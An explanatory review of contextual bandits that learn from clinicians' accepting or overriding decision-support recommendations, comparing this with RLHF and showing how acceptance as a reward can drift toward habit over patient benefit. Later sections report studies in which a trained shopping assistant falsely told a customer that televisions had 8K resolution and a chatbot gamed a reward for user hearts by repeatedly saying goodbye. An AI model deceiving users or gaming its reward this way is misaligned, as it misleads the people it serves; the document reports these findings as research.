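# Learning from clinicians' accept and reject decisions with contextual bandits: drift toward habit, unsafe preferences and safeguards

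## How a decision-support system learns from accept and reject

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician an alert or a recommendation about a particular patient. A simple example is a warning that appears when a doctor prescribes a drug to a patient with a known allergy to it, taken from the survey of Dutch general practitioners *For which clinical rules do doctors want decision support, and why?*. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) dates the first such systems to the 1980s. Today they commonly run inside the electronic medical record, so the advice can appear while the clinician orders a test or writes a prescription.

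A fixed allergy rule stays the same however often doctors dismiss it, but some newer software changes in response. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma, 2026), a review of 75 studies, describes a transition from passive to adaptive decision support. One way to make a system adaptive is to let it learn from clinicians' responses, so that it gives accepted advice more often and rejected advice less often. This could spare clinicians a good deal of useless advice. But the advice clinicians accept is not always the advice that helps their patients, and a system that learns only from acceptance may come to favor familiar or easy advice over safer advice.

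### Three responses to a recommendation

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) formalize the interaction in *Learning from Disagreement*. The system observes the patient's state and makes a recommendation. The clinician then accepts it, modifies it by doing something different but related, or rejects it and takes another course, which may be unrelated to the recommendation. If the system recommends 10 mg of a drug, prescribing 5 mg is a modification, and referring the patient elsewhere is a rejection. Both are overrides, meaning decisions by a clinician not to follow an alert or recommendation.

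In practice, clinicians also delay or ignore recommendations, as Zhao (2026) points out in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, so a learning system needs a rule for unanswered alerts. It also needs a rule for modifications, because scoring the 5 mg prescription as a complete failure ignores the doctor's agreement about the drug.

An override is not in itself a mistake. *A survey of factors affecting clinician acceptance of clinical decision support* includes cases where the doctor has no good alternative to the drug or the patient has tolerated it before. It also cites studies in which clinicians overrode 54 to 91% of suggestions although almost all the alerts were true positives. US law expects clinicians to judge for themselves. It exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, and one of the criteria listed in Covington's *5 Key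 Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model, typically a language model, on human judgements, usually comparisons of two outputs. Singh and colleagues treat a clinician's override as the same kind of data, a preference for another action over the one the software recommended.

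### The contextual bandit

A contextual bandit is one of the simplest algorithms that can learn from such responses. "Bandit" is slang for a slot machine. A gambler in front of several machines with unknown payouts can find the best one only by playing, and every coin spent on finding out is a coin not spent on the machine that looks best so far. "Contextual" means that the algorithm receives some information before each play. In decision support, one round goes like this:

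1. The algorithm observes the context: the patient's age, kidney function and current drugs, say, and perhaps which clinician is on duty.
2. It chooses one arm, meaning one of the recommendations it is able to make.
3. It receives a reward, a number, for that arm only. The simplest scheme gives 1 for an acceptance and 0 for an override.
4. It updates its estimate of how much reward that arm brings in contexts like this one, and waits for the next patient.

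The third step sets bandits apart from ordinary machine learning. If a doctor sees recommendation A and accepts it, the data don't show whether she would have accepted B. The system's choices therefore determine what it can learn about.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) illustrates contextual bandits with a doctor who chooses treatments. The doctor acts as the algorithm, and the reward depends on how the treatment turns out. In an adaptive decision-support system, the software acts as the algorithm, and if acceptance is the reward, it comes from the doctor's response to the recommendation rather than the patient's response to treatment.

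No two patients are quite alike, so an algorithm that learned about each context separately would learn very slowly. Foster and Rakhlin show that the losses of such an algorithm grow with the number of contexts. Practical algorithms instead fit a model that applies what it learns from one patient to similar ones, so clinicians' responses in one group of patients also affect the advice for another. The standard theory also assumes that today's advice does not change which contexts come next, which is convenient for web pages but doubtful on a ward.

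#### Exploration

Always choosing the arm with the best record so far can leave an algorithm stuck with a worse arm. In an example from Foster and Rakhlin, one arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives a reward of 1 three times out of four and otherwise nothing, so it is better on average. An algorithm tries each arm once, then always picks the one with the higher observed average. One time in four, the better arm gives nothing on its single trial, and the algorithm never tries it again.

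The remedy is exploration, which means choosing an option that does not currently look best in order to learn about it. Thompson sampling is a standard rule for doing this. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) introduces it for rewards of one and zero, which here correspond to accept and override. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true acceptance rate. This is a beta distribution, whose two parameters work as running counts. They can both start at 1, which makes every rate from 0 to 100% equally plausible. An acceptance adds 1 to the first count and an override adds 1 to the second. At each round, the algorithm draws one random value from each arm's distribution and recommends the arm with the highest draw.

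As an invented example, suppose the system has shown two options ten times each, and clinicians accepted the first eight times and the second five times. The counts are now 9 and 3 for the first option, and 6 and 6 for the second. The second option's draw will be higher about 9% of the time, and the system will then recommend it despite its lower acceptance rate. After a hundred showings of each at the same acceptance rates, this would almost never happen, so exploration declines automatically as evidence accumulates.

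#### Regret

Regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. Write f(x, a) for the average reward of arm a in context x, and a* for the best arm in that context. After T rounds the regret is

R(T) = Σ [ f(xₜ, a*ₜ) − f(xₜ, aₜ) ], summed over the rounds t = 1 to T.

A good algorithm makes the average loss per round, R(T)/T, shrink toward zero. Thompson sampling does this under standard conditions. However, the formula doesn't specify what the reward measures, and a claim of low regret means very little without that information.

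### When acceptance is the reward

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that in online advertising, where the reward is a click, maximising expected reward means maximising the expected number of clicks. If the reward is instead a clinician's acceptance, the same algorithm maximises acceptance.

Suppose a system can recommend option A, which clinicians know well, or option B, which they know less well. All the numbers in this example are invented. Clinicians accept A 80% of the time, and it helps 50% of the patients who get it. They accept B 50% of the time, and it helps 70%. Patients who don't get B benefit 50% of the time, whatever they get instead. Assume for now that clinicians use B only when the system recommends it, and that their overrides are unrelated to which patients would benefit.

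Showing B then helps 60% of patients (0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50%), while showing A helps 50% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 50%).

| Per 1,000 patients (invented numbers) | System shows A | System shows B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that clinicians accept | 800 | 500 |
| Patients who benefit after an acceptance | 400 | 350 |
| Patients who benefit after an override | 100 | 250 |
| All patients who benefit | 500 | 600 |

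Only the first row reaches a bandit with acceptance as its reward. It compares 80% with 50% and settles on A.

Showing B instead of A loses 0.3 acceptances on average, so a good algorithm soon stops showing B, and its regret per patient, counted in acceptances, falls toward zero. If regret is counted in patients who benefit, each showing of A instead adds 0.1, indefinitely. Over 10,000 patients, about 1,000 fewer people benefit than if the system had shown B. A more efficient algorithm would not help, because it would only settle on A sooner. This is preference drift, the movement of a system's advice toward what its users accept without a matching gain for patients.

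The example holds for a wide range of acceptance rates. With these rates of benefit, showing B is better for patients whenever clinicians accept it at all, since each acceptance replaces a 50% chance of benefit with a 70% one. But the bandit will rank A above B until clinicians accept B more than 80% of the time.

#### Why acceptance still matters

A system should still take acceptance into account. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) assume that the decision-maker follows the recommendation with probability θ and falls back on usual practice with probability 1 − θ. The two sums above use this formula, with a different θ for each option. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet look for the advice that gives the best results given that people will follow only some of it, and they say explicitly that they do not aim to raise adherence for its own sake.

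Add an invented option C, which helps 90% of patients but which clinicians accept only 10% of the time. Recommending C helps 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 50% = 54% of patients. So C is the best treatment, B is the best recommendation, and A is the recommendation clinicians accept most. Della Penna (2026), in *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?*, separates the value of a treatment if the system could simply assign it from the value of a recommendation in the current workflow, where clinicians can override it. A hospital that has to keep its current workflow should care about B, but one that could train its staff to use C should want to know about C. The acceptance rate only weights the benefit in these calculations, which is no reason to make acceptance the goal.

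The assumption that overrides are unrelated to benefit was a simplification, and Della Penna shows how much it can matter. In his example, each of two treatments is right for half the patients, and only the clinician can see the sign that shows which one a patient needs. Any fixed choice by the algorithm succeeds half the time, while a recommendation that lets the clinician choose succeeds every time.

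Now suppose that clinicians accept B only for patients it will help, and that half of the remaining patients benefit from usual practice. Showing B then helps 50% + 25% = 75% of patients. Only 70% would benefit if everyone received B, so the overrides improve outcomes. But B's acceptance rate is still 50%, so the bandit still settles on A. The clinicians' good judgement makes acceptance a worse guide here, because the loss from choosing A grows from 10 patients in every hundred to 25.

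#### Why designers might use it anyway

Acceptance is a practical signal because it arrives at once and for nearly every recommendation. Outcomes take longer to measure, and the follow-up measures that Singh and colleagues mention include blood pressure at 30 days and hospital admission within 90 days. Zhao notes that deaths are too rare to give a steady signal and that rewarding short hospital stays can reward sending patients home too early. Adherence, which Zhao also lists, may not reflect whether the treatment does any good.

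It is sensible to treat any convenient reward as a proxy and to keep checking whether it still represents the intended goal. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm for an app-based mHealth intervention* (2025) describes a bandit for a health app whose designers did this. They chose a reward that the app could measure passively, warned that it might lead the algorithm to send fewer messages than they wanted late in the trial, and planned to check afterwards whether it had been suitable.

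Switching the reward to patient outcomes would fix the A and B example, but when the system recommends B and the clinician does something else, it is unclear which option should get credit for the outcome. Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016) compare several answers in *Compliance-Aware Bandits*. In the example, B scores higher than A whether the system credits its recommendation (60% for B) or the treatment the patient received (70% for B).

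In other cases, it matters a great deal whether the algorithm credits the treatment received or the recommendation. Della Penna and colleagues imagine a treatment that harms everyone slightly. Healthy, wealthy patients always take it, while poorer, sicker patients take it only on prescription. If enough of the patients are healthy, an algorithm that credits the treatment received will rank the harmful treatment above no treatment, because the people who take it were doing better to begin with. Similarly, if doctors mostly gave B to their more robust patients, B would look better than it is. Crediting the recommendation avoids this error and keeps the usual guarantees on regret, though the algorithm learns more slowly in some settings.

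Those guarantees concern regret over recommendations, which is only one way to measure regret even when outcomes are the reward. *Instrument-Armed Bandits* (Kallus, 2017) shows that a standard algorithm whose average regret on this measure goes to zero will, in general, still fall short of the best treatment for people who follow advice by a constant amount per round.

### Style, habit and danger

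The acceptance rates in the example, 80% and 50%, are compatible with very different situations, and only some of them are cause for worry.

The bandit may have learned a working style. Clinicians differ in whether they prefer one large adjustment or several small ones, and in whether they want to see the reasons or the dose first. Singh and colleagues similarly treat a preference for a formal over a casual tone in text as legitimate. If A and B had both helped 50% of patients, settling on A would have harmed nobody and spared clinicians some irritation.

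In the example as it stands, the bandit has learned a habit that leaves patients worse off, though no single decision looks wrong. Treatment A helps half the people who get it, so a colleague reviewing any one chart would find nothing to object to. The loss appears only when someone compares outcomes across many patients. Style and habit can also be hard to tell apart in advance. *Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Agent Ventilator Decision Support with Contextual Bandit Preference Learning* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype whose bandit can learn anything from a taste for small steps to the priority a clinician gives to protecting the lungs, which is hardly a matter of taste.

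A preference is dangerous if it exposes particular patients to serious harm, even if the average outcome barely changes. Learning from overridden drug alerts can produce such a preference. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, reports that clinicians override roughly 90 to 95% of alerts and that inappropriate overrides can put patients at risk of fatal drug reactions. Suppose a bandit can either show an allergy warning or stay silent, and its reward is 1 for a warning that the clinician heeds, −1 for one that the clinician dismisses, and 0 for silence. At an override rate of 90%, the average reward for showing the warning is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8. Silence has a higher reward, so the bandit learns to stay silent, even in the one case in ten where the warning would have changed the prescription.

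More context could help the bandit keep showing the useful warnings, but only if clinicians accept warnings more often when the danger is greater. Alert fatigue, the reduced attention that follows many irrelevant or repeated alerts, weakens that connection. A tired doctor who dismisses a warning about a severe allergy gives the bandit the same −1 as a careful doctor who dismisses it knowing that the patient has taken the drug for years.

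## How bandit feedback differs from reinforcement learning from human feedback

The parallel that Singh and colleagues draw between overrides and RLHF data is only partial. An RLHF rater usually compares two answers, while a clinician responds to one recommendation about a real patient.

### The standard RLHF procedure

RLHF usually starts from a language model that has already learned to follow instructions from example answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages after that.

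In the first stage, the model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. To turn such choices into numbers, developers assume that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the rater's choice depends on the difference between the two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

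Under the Bradley–Terry formula, two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by 1 point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 3 points wins 95%. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) derives such choices from hidden scores with random noise added, so the better answer usually wins. Adding 10 points to both scores doesn't change the win rates, so comparisons can show how far apart two answers are but not whether either is good.

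Developers then fit a reward model to predict the scores by minimising the average of −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where y⁺ is the answer the rater chose and y⁻ is the other one. This quantity is large when the reward model scores y⁻ much higher than y⁺.

In the second stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Chittepu and colleagues note that maximising the score alone tends to make the answers worse. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving far from a reference model, usually the language model as it stood before this stage:

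maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much their probabilities for the possible answers differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

### RLHF as a contextual bandit

When each prompt gets a single answer, this second stage is a contextual bandit problem. The prompt is the context, every possible answer is an arm, and the reward model's score is the reward. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents RLHF in this form, as a one-step decision process. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, note that RLHF differs from an ordinary contextual bandit problem in that people supply comparisons rather than rewards and the objective includes the penalty.

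Other differences come from the setting. The table gives the usual arrangement on each side, though mixed forms exist.

| | Standard RLHF | Bandit learning from clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Which of two outputs is better | Acceptance or override of one recommendation |
| Collection | Mostly before the policy trains | During use |
| Exploration | Text for a rater to read | Advice about a patient |
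| Reference penalty | Usual | Not in the basic algorithm |
| Who judges | A pool of raters | One clinician or a group of them |
| Timing of the judgement | Before any consequences | Before the outcome, which may become known later |

### One verdict or a comparison of two

Judging a single option involves an implicit comparison. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) models a rating as a comparison between the option and an unstated threshold. For accept and reject decisions, the simplest version is P(accept a) = σ( r(a) − θ ), where r(a) is the option's score and θ is the score at which the person is equally likely to accept or reject.

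Fageot and colleagues use a single threshold for everybody, but in practice a thumbs-up can mean different things from different people, as Goldberger and Rudi (2026) point out in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*. As an invented example, suppose recommendations A and B are equally good, and a lenient doctor accepts either one 90% of the time while a strict doctor accepts either one 50% of the time. If the lenient doctor happens to see three quarters of A's showings and one quarter of B's, A's acceptance rate is 80% and B's is 60%, entirely because the lenient doctor saw A more often. A side-by-side comparison avoids this problem because the same person judges both options at once, so the threshold cancels out. An accept-and-reject system can also correct for it, but only if it records who responded.

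Comparisons take more effort, and many provide little information, such as when the two options compared turn out to be the worst ones, an example Goldberger and Rudi give. They suggest using ratings first to find roughly which options are good, then comparisons to rank those. In simulations by Fageot and colleagues, a mixture of the two beat either alone on the same budget when the order of the top options mattered most. A hospital could do something similar by occasionally asking clinicians to choose between two of its most often accepted recommendations, shown side by side. Algorithms known as dueling bandits learn from comparisons alone, though Goldberger and Rudi warn that these algorithms tend to need a very large number of comparisons.

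Neither comparisons nor accept/reject decisions record how much is at stake. Whitfill (2025) proves in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm using only comparisons can reliably find the model people would most prefer, because comparisons don't show how much correcting a factual error on one prompt matters relative to improving the style on another. Whitfill proposes asking people how much they would pay for the better answer. Clinicians' accept and reject decisions have the same defect, because overriding a trivial suggestion and overriding a lifesaving one both give a reward of 0.

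### What accept, modify and reject reveal

The hidden comparison also explains what a system can learn from each of a clinician's three responses. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) interprets many kinds of human feedback as a choice from a set of options, roughly in line with what the person wants. To learn from the choice, an algorithm has to know what the other options were.

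An acceptance means that the clinician preferred the recommendation to whatever she would otherwise have done. Singh and colleagues write its probability as

P(accept) = σ( β · [R(recommendation) − R(default)] ),

where R is the true value of an action, the default is the clinician's usual course, and β reflects how reliably she responds to the difference. The system often doesn't know the default. A recommendation may therefore do badly in a specialist clinic, where usual practice is excellent, and well in a clinic where usual practice is poor, although its value to patients is the same in both. Some acceptances say almost nothing: Singh and colleagues describe a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without critical evaluation.

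A rejection alone supplies only half of a comparison. If a clinician rejects a recommended drug, the system records which option lost but not which one won. The clinician may have referred the patient to a specialist, prescribed a different drug or decided that no treatment was necessary. Each alternative would form a different pair with the rejected drug, and the Bradley–Terry formula needs the scores of both options in the pair. Jeon and colleagues similarly treat punishment of a robot as a sign that the person expected some other behavior, which the robot may never have observed. They warn that guessing the missing options wrongly can lead an algorithm to infer a worse reward.

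The medical record sometimes shows what the clinician ordered instead of the rejected recommendation, which gives the system a complete comparison pair. Singh and colleagues consider such a pair more informative than a standard RLHF comparison because the clinician's alternative may be something the system would never have recommended. When a doctor dismisses a drug alert, the alternative is usually obvious because the doctor goes ahead with the prescription that triggered it.

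A simple bandit can learn by comparing acceptance rates over many patients, without knowing what clinicians would have done otherwise. But these rates measure only how often clinicians prefer each recommendation to their default. The bandit doesn't learn what those defaults were or whether it should recommend them.

A modification gives the most information. If the system recommends 10 mg and the clinician prescribes 5 mg, she preferred 5 mg to 10 mg. Singh and colleagues also take the closeness of the two doses as a sign that the recommendation was nearly right, and the change as the direction in which to improve it.

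Users of writing assistants produce the same kind of data when they correct a draft. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, distinguish three ways to learn from such an edit:

- The corrected text can serve as an example to imitate.
- The two versions form a preference pair, with the corrected text as the winner.
- The size of the edit can serve as a cost to minimise.

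Imitation assumes that the user's version is right, but Misra and colleagues point out that a user may only partly improve a draft. For example, 5 mg might be better than 10 mg without being the best dose. The preference pair requires only that the edited version is better than the original. The third method, minimising corrections, has the same problem as learning from acceptance, because it favors whatever people leave alone. In tests with simulated users on two tasks, a combination of methods did better than any single one.

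### Biased ratings and biased comparisons

If clinicians' verdicts are biased toward the familiar, asking for comparisons instead might seem a natural remedy. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, work out when it would help. They begin with a widely used model of a person's rating of option a in situation s:

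rating = r(s, a) + Δ(s, a) + ε.

Here r is the true reward, Δ is the person's bias for or against that option in that situation, and ε is random noise with a mean of zero. More data averages out the noise but not the bias. If the bias is large enough to reverse the order of two options, the worse one has the higher expected rating, and no amount of data will reveal the mistake.

The earlier invented example illustrates this. Showing A helps 50% of patients and showing B helps 60%, but clinicians accept A 80% of the time and B 50% of the time. Used as a measure of benefit, acceptance overstates A by 30 percentage points and understates B by 10, so A appears 30 points better when B is actually 10 points better.

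Ji and colleagues think the additive model is unrealistic because it lets bias prevent a rater from recognizing the best option on average. They propose another model, in which bias can stretch or squeeze the rating scale but never changes the order of the options. Their results for ratings depend on that assumption. It may be reasonable for someone who grades chatbot answers, but it is in doubt when a clinician prefers a familiar treatment.

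Even with the order intact, ratings can do worse than comparisons. Ji and colleagues study algorithms that learn from a fixed dataset, and they find two problems:

- **Patchy data and unruly noise.** A standard cautious algorithm marks down options that have few ratings. If the noise produces extreme ratings more often than the usual theory allows, and some options appear rarely in the data, a few freak ratings can still mislead it. In the worst case its loss never shrinks to zero, however large the dataset.
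- **A distorted scale.** Suppose that raters in effect square the true reward. Options worth 0.1 and 0.2 then get average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03 and is harder to detect. In this example the loss falls with the fourth root of the number of ratings, and halving it takes 16 times as much data.

With unbiased comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the loss is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes only about four times as much data. The data must cover the options the best policy would choose, but need not cover every other option.

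This advantage depends on the comparisons being unbiased. Ji and colleagues next assume that raters apply the same distorted scale when they compare options. For a simple problem with two options, they prove that comparisons then need more samples than ratings do, unless the ratings are very noisy. The threshold is a noise variance of 4, for ratings whose averages lie between 0 and 1. A score that can only be 0 or 1, such as acceptance, has a variance of at most 0.25. They conclude that comparisons probably work well in practice because people are less biased when they compare, but they infer this from the success of RLHF and did not measure it.

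So whether side-by-side choices would reduce clinicians' preference for familiar treatments is an empirical question. If clinicians had the same bias when comparing treatments, so that A seemed worth 0.8 to them and B 0.5, they would choose A about 57% of the time under the Bradley–Terry formula, and the reward model would rank A first. The bias is also constant in these models, but a preference for a treatment may grow with use.

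### Exploration and the reference penalty

In standard RLHF, trying out an unpromising option means generating a poor answer, which a rater reads and rejects. In a live decision-support system, it means showing a clinician a recommendation that looks inferior and that the clinician may follow. The clinician's ability to override it gives the patient some protection, but least when the clinician accepts nearly everything.

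Live learning has the advantage that it can correct overestimates. When a reward model fitted to old comparisons overrates some unusual kind of answer, training can push the language model toward that answer without any rater seeing it. A bandit that overrates a recommendation will show it to clinicians, and repeated overrides will then correct the estimate. If the bandit underrates a recommendation, however, it may stop showing it altogether and so get no feedback to correct the estimate. Overrides can correct only errors about whether clinicians will accept a recommendation.

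The reference penalty changes this picture. Wu and colleagues show that with the penalty, the best policy has the form

π(a | x) ∝ π_ref(a | x) · exp( η · r(x, a) ),

where η is the inverse of the penalty strength β. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no option's probability can fall below e^(−η) times its probability under the reference policy, or rise above e^η times that probability. An ordinary bandit has no such floor, and its best policy simply picks the best-looking option every time.

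Suppose a system starts by recommending A and B equally often and learns from acceptance, with the same invented acceptance rates of 80% for A and 50% for B. With a strong penalty (η = 1), it ends up recommending A 57% of the time. With a weak penalty (η = 10), it recommends A 95% of the time, and with no penalty it recommends only A. The penalty reduces the drift toward A but does not prevent it. It also keeps the system close to the reference policy it started from, so if that policy came from existing habits and rarely recommended B, B would stay rare.

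Because no option disappears, Wu and colleagues can prove that an RLHF algorithm needs no exploration bonus. In each round, the algorithm draws one answer from the policy that looks best on current estimates and another from the reference policy, then obtains a comparison of the two. Its total regret, measured on the objective that includes the penalty, grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. The bound also contains a factor of e^η, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the penalty gets weaker.

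A minimum probability for every option is convenient when generating text. On a ward, it would keep a harmful option among the possible recommendations indefinitely, so a hospital would have to remove unsafe options from the list before applying such a method.

A system can also combine fixed data with live learning. Misra and colleagues first train several models on stored edits, then let a bandit choose among them during use, based on how much users edit the results. Because the bandit has only a handful of models to choose from, an organization could test each one before anyone relied on it.

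### Who judges, and when

Companies usually pay RLHF raters and give them written guidelines. Clinicians respond to recommendations as part of their own work, so their responses cost nothing extra to collect. Singh and colleagues estimate that a clinician with 200 chronically ill patients would produce 400 to 600 responses a week. Fifty such clinicians would produce 500,000 to 750,000 in six months, which they consider comparable to a large RLHF campaign. They present these figures as illustrations rather than measurements.

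Misra and colleagues expect users' edits to be reasonably good because users have a stake in solving their own problems. This argument is weaker in medicine because a clinician who overrides a recommendation is judging on behalf of a patient, whereas someone who edits an email is the person it has to satisfy.

The number of people giving feedback also matters. A bandit that adapts to one clinician can learn how she likes to work, but it has no responses from colleagues to offset her mistakes. Pooling responses from several clinicians reduces the effect of individual quirks, but not of habits that the whole department shares. Singh and colleagues object that standard RLHF treats all raters as equally competent, and propose giving more weight to clinicians with more skill in the relevant area.

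RLHF raters and clinicians both normally give feedback before the outcome is known. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects a shopping assistant. A language model played the customer, who could not see the products' features and had to rely on the assistant. The customer scored −1 for buying something that lacked a required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase at a good price.

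When the assistant trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while the customer's actual score fell below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, although neither did. When Liang and colleagues instead simulated the purchase and its result before asking for the rating, satisfaction and the actual score rose together. The assistant trained on these later ratings also did better in a study with human participants.

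The experiment concerns simulated shopping, and a bandit that chooses from a fixed list of recommendations has less room to mislead than a model that writes its own text. But in both cases, a rating given before the outcome is known measures the rater's expectations, which the system's own output can raise. A clinician accepting a treatment, like a customer at the checkout, decides before seeing the result.

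Medicine offers a remedy that standard RLHF lacks, because the patient's later condition can confirm or contradict the clinician's choice. But Singh and colleagues stress that a patient who enters hospital after an override might have done so anyway, and that it takes careful causal analysis to tell whether the override led to the admission.

### Language models trained on live reactions

Some developers now train language models on reactions from ordinary users, which brings RLHF much closer to the clinical case. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this with Meta's chatbot. Users could attach a heart, called a Love Reaction, to any message, and about 0.1% of messages got one. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a message would get a heart, counting every message without one as a 0. A clinical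 system that scored silence as rejection would treat unanswered alerts the same way.

Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's scores correlated at 0.95 with the actual changes in the rate of Love Reactions (hearts). But the model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones.

Han and colleagues then trained chatbots on a weighted sum of three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, and tested them on live users with at least a million prompts for each version. A small weight on hearts raised the rate of Love Reactions by 9.7% and lowered helpfulness scores by 4%. A larger weight raised the rate by 28% and lowered helpfulness scores by 16%. Users often give a heart as a conversation ends, and the chatbots learned this pattern. In the version with the larger weight, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot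 sometimes said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

In this large test on real users, optimising a convenient binary signal made the product worse by another measure. The test can't show how clinicians would behave, since they have professional duties and putting a heart on a chat message is a much more casual act than writing a prescription. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) is more cautious with such signals. It uses predicted thumbs-ups and predicted continuation of the conversation only to select training examples for its chat model, and it calls the effective use of user signals in reinforcement learning an open question.

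A chatbot's refusal is the closest parallel to a clinical alert, such as a drug warning, because both are unwelcome. People seldom reward a chatbot for declining a request, even when it is right to decline, so Han and colleagues' reward model sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores. Filtering these cases out of the training data helped only slightly, and the researchers relied instead on the separate safety reward, trained on experts' comparisons. Even with that reward, both versions trained on hearts scored lower on safety than the version trained without them.

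## Mathematical results on feedback that favours the familiar

The rating biases discussed so far stay constant however often clinicians use a treatment. But if clinicians' preference for a treatment grows as they use it, each recommendation can strengthen the preference the bandit learns from. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs change the data it later learns from. The work on such loops described here consists of proofs and computer simulations, which show what follows from particular assumptions about people but not whether clinicians fit those assumptions.

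### When use makes an option look better

*On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann, 2025) models hiring at a company. Each arm is a group of people with similar traits, and choosing an arm means hiring someone from that group, who then joins the hiring committee. Because people tend to prefer those who resemble them, the committee then rates candidates from that group more highly. The group's true value never changes, but the algorithm receives only the committee's ratings.

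Arm i has a fixed true value μᵢ, and the average reward that the algorithm observes from it at time t is

observed reward = μᵢ · f(sᵢ), where sᵢ = (cᵢ + Tᵢ) / (c + t − 1).

Here cᵢ is the arm's starting count, which represents the committee's initial leanings, and c is the sum of all starting counts. Tᵢ is the number of times the algorithm has chosen the arm so far, so sᵢ is the arm's share of all choices. The function f never falls as that share rises. Faw and colleagues measure regret in true value, which the algorithm never observes.

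In the simplest version, f(s) = s. One of their simulations has two arms with true values of 0.4 and 0.6. The worse arm has a starting count of 100 and the better arm a starting count of 10. The expected observed rewards are then

- worse arm: 0.4 × 100/110 ≈ 0.36
- better arm: 0.6 × 10/110 ≈ 0.05

The worse arm looks almost seven times as good as the better one. If the algorithm chooses the worse arm another hundred times, the figures become 0.38 and 0.03, even though the better arm has changed only in its share of the choices.

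In this example, the better arm looks better only if 0.6s is more than 0.4(1 − s), so it needs more than 40% of all choices. This is a tipping point because an algorithm that follows the observed rewards lowers the arm's share further when it is below 40% and raises it when it is above. From starting counts of 100 and 10, the algorithm would have to choose the better arm 57 times in a row to bring its share above 40%.

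Ordinary exploration doesn't solve the problem. The upper-confidence-bound rule, a standard alternative to Thompson sampling, adds a bonus of √(2 ln t / Tᵢ) to each arm's average observed reward and picks the arm with the highest total. The bonus is large for arms with few trials, so the rule keeps trying neglected arms. In an ordinary bandit problem, these trials would eventually reveal the better arm. Here, a neglected arm's small share reduces its reward each time it is tried, so it again appears to be a bad choice.

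Faw and colleagues prove that the regret of this rule can grow in proportion to time. In their proof, the two arms have true values of 0.9 and 0.8, and the starting counts are 10 for the better arm and about two million for the worse one. Over any period of at least 16,207 rounds, the expected regret is at least 0.098 per round, close to the maximum of 0.1 that results from choosing the worse arm every time.

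The failure also occurs with less extreme starting counts. In simulations with true values of 0.4 and 0.6, the rule and two other standard algorithms usually favored the worse arm when it had a large head start. They sometimes did so even when the better arm had the head start, because a few unlucky early results can push its share below the tipping point. Faw and colleagues add that, with yes-or-no rewards, the rule's expected regret grows in proportion to time for any fixed starting counts.

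### Correcting the feedback or equalizing use

If the algorithm knew f exactly, it could divide each observed reward by f(sᵢ) and recover the true value on average. In the example, the better arm's share is 1/11, so the algorithm would multiply its rewards by 11, which multiplies their variance by 121. With yes-or-no feedback, the corrected reward is 11 about 5% of the time and 0 otherwise. Its average is the true value, 0.6, but its variance is 6.2, compared with 0.24 for an unbiased yes-or-no reward with the same average. Estimating the arm's value to the same precision would therefore take about 26 times as many trials.

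The correction also gets noisier as the arm's share falls, so the algorithm learns least about the option it has chosen least often. In a simulation of 200,000 rounds by Faw and colleagues, one algorithm had much higher regret with corrected rewards than with the true rewards.

A better method is to keep the shares equal. The elimination algorithm that Faw and colleagues analyze doesn't need to know f. It works in rounds:

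1. Try every remaining arm the same number of times, taking them in turn.
2. Average each arm's observed rewards from this round only.
3. Drop any arm that trails the leader by more than a threshold, which is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on.
4. Start the next round with about four times as many trials per arm, because smaller differences take more data to detect.

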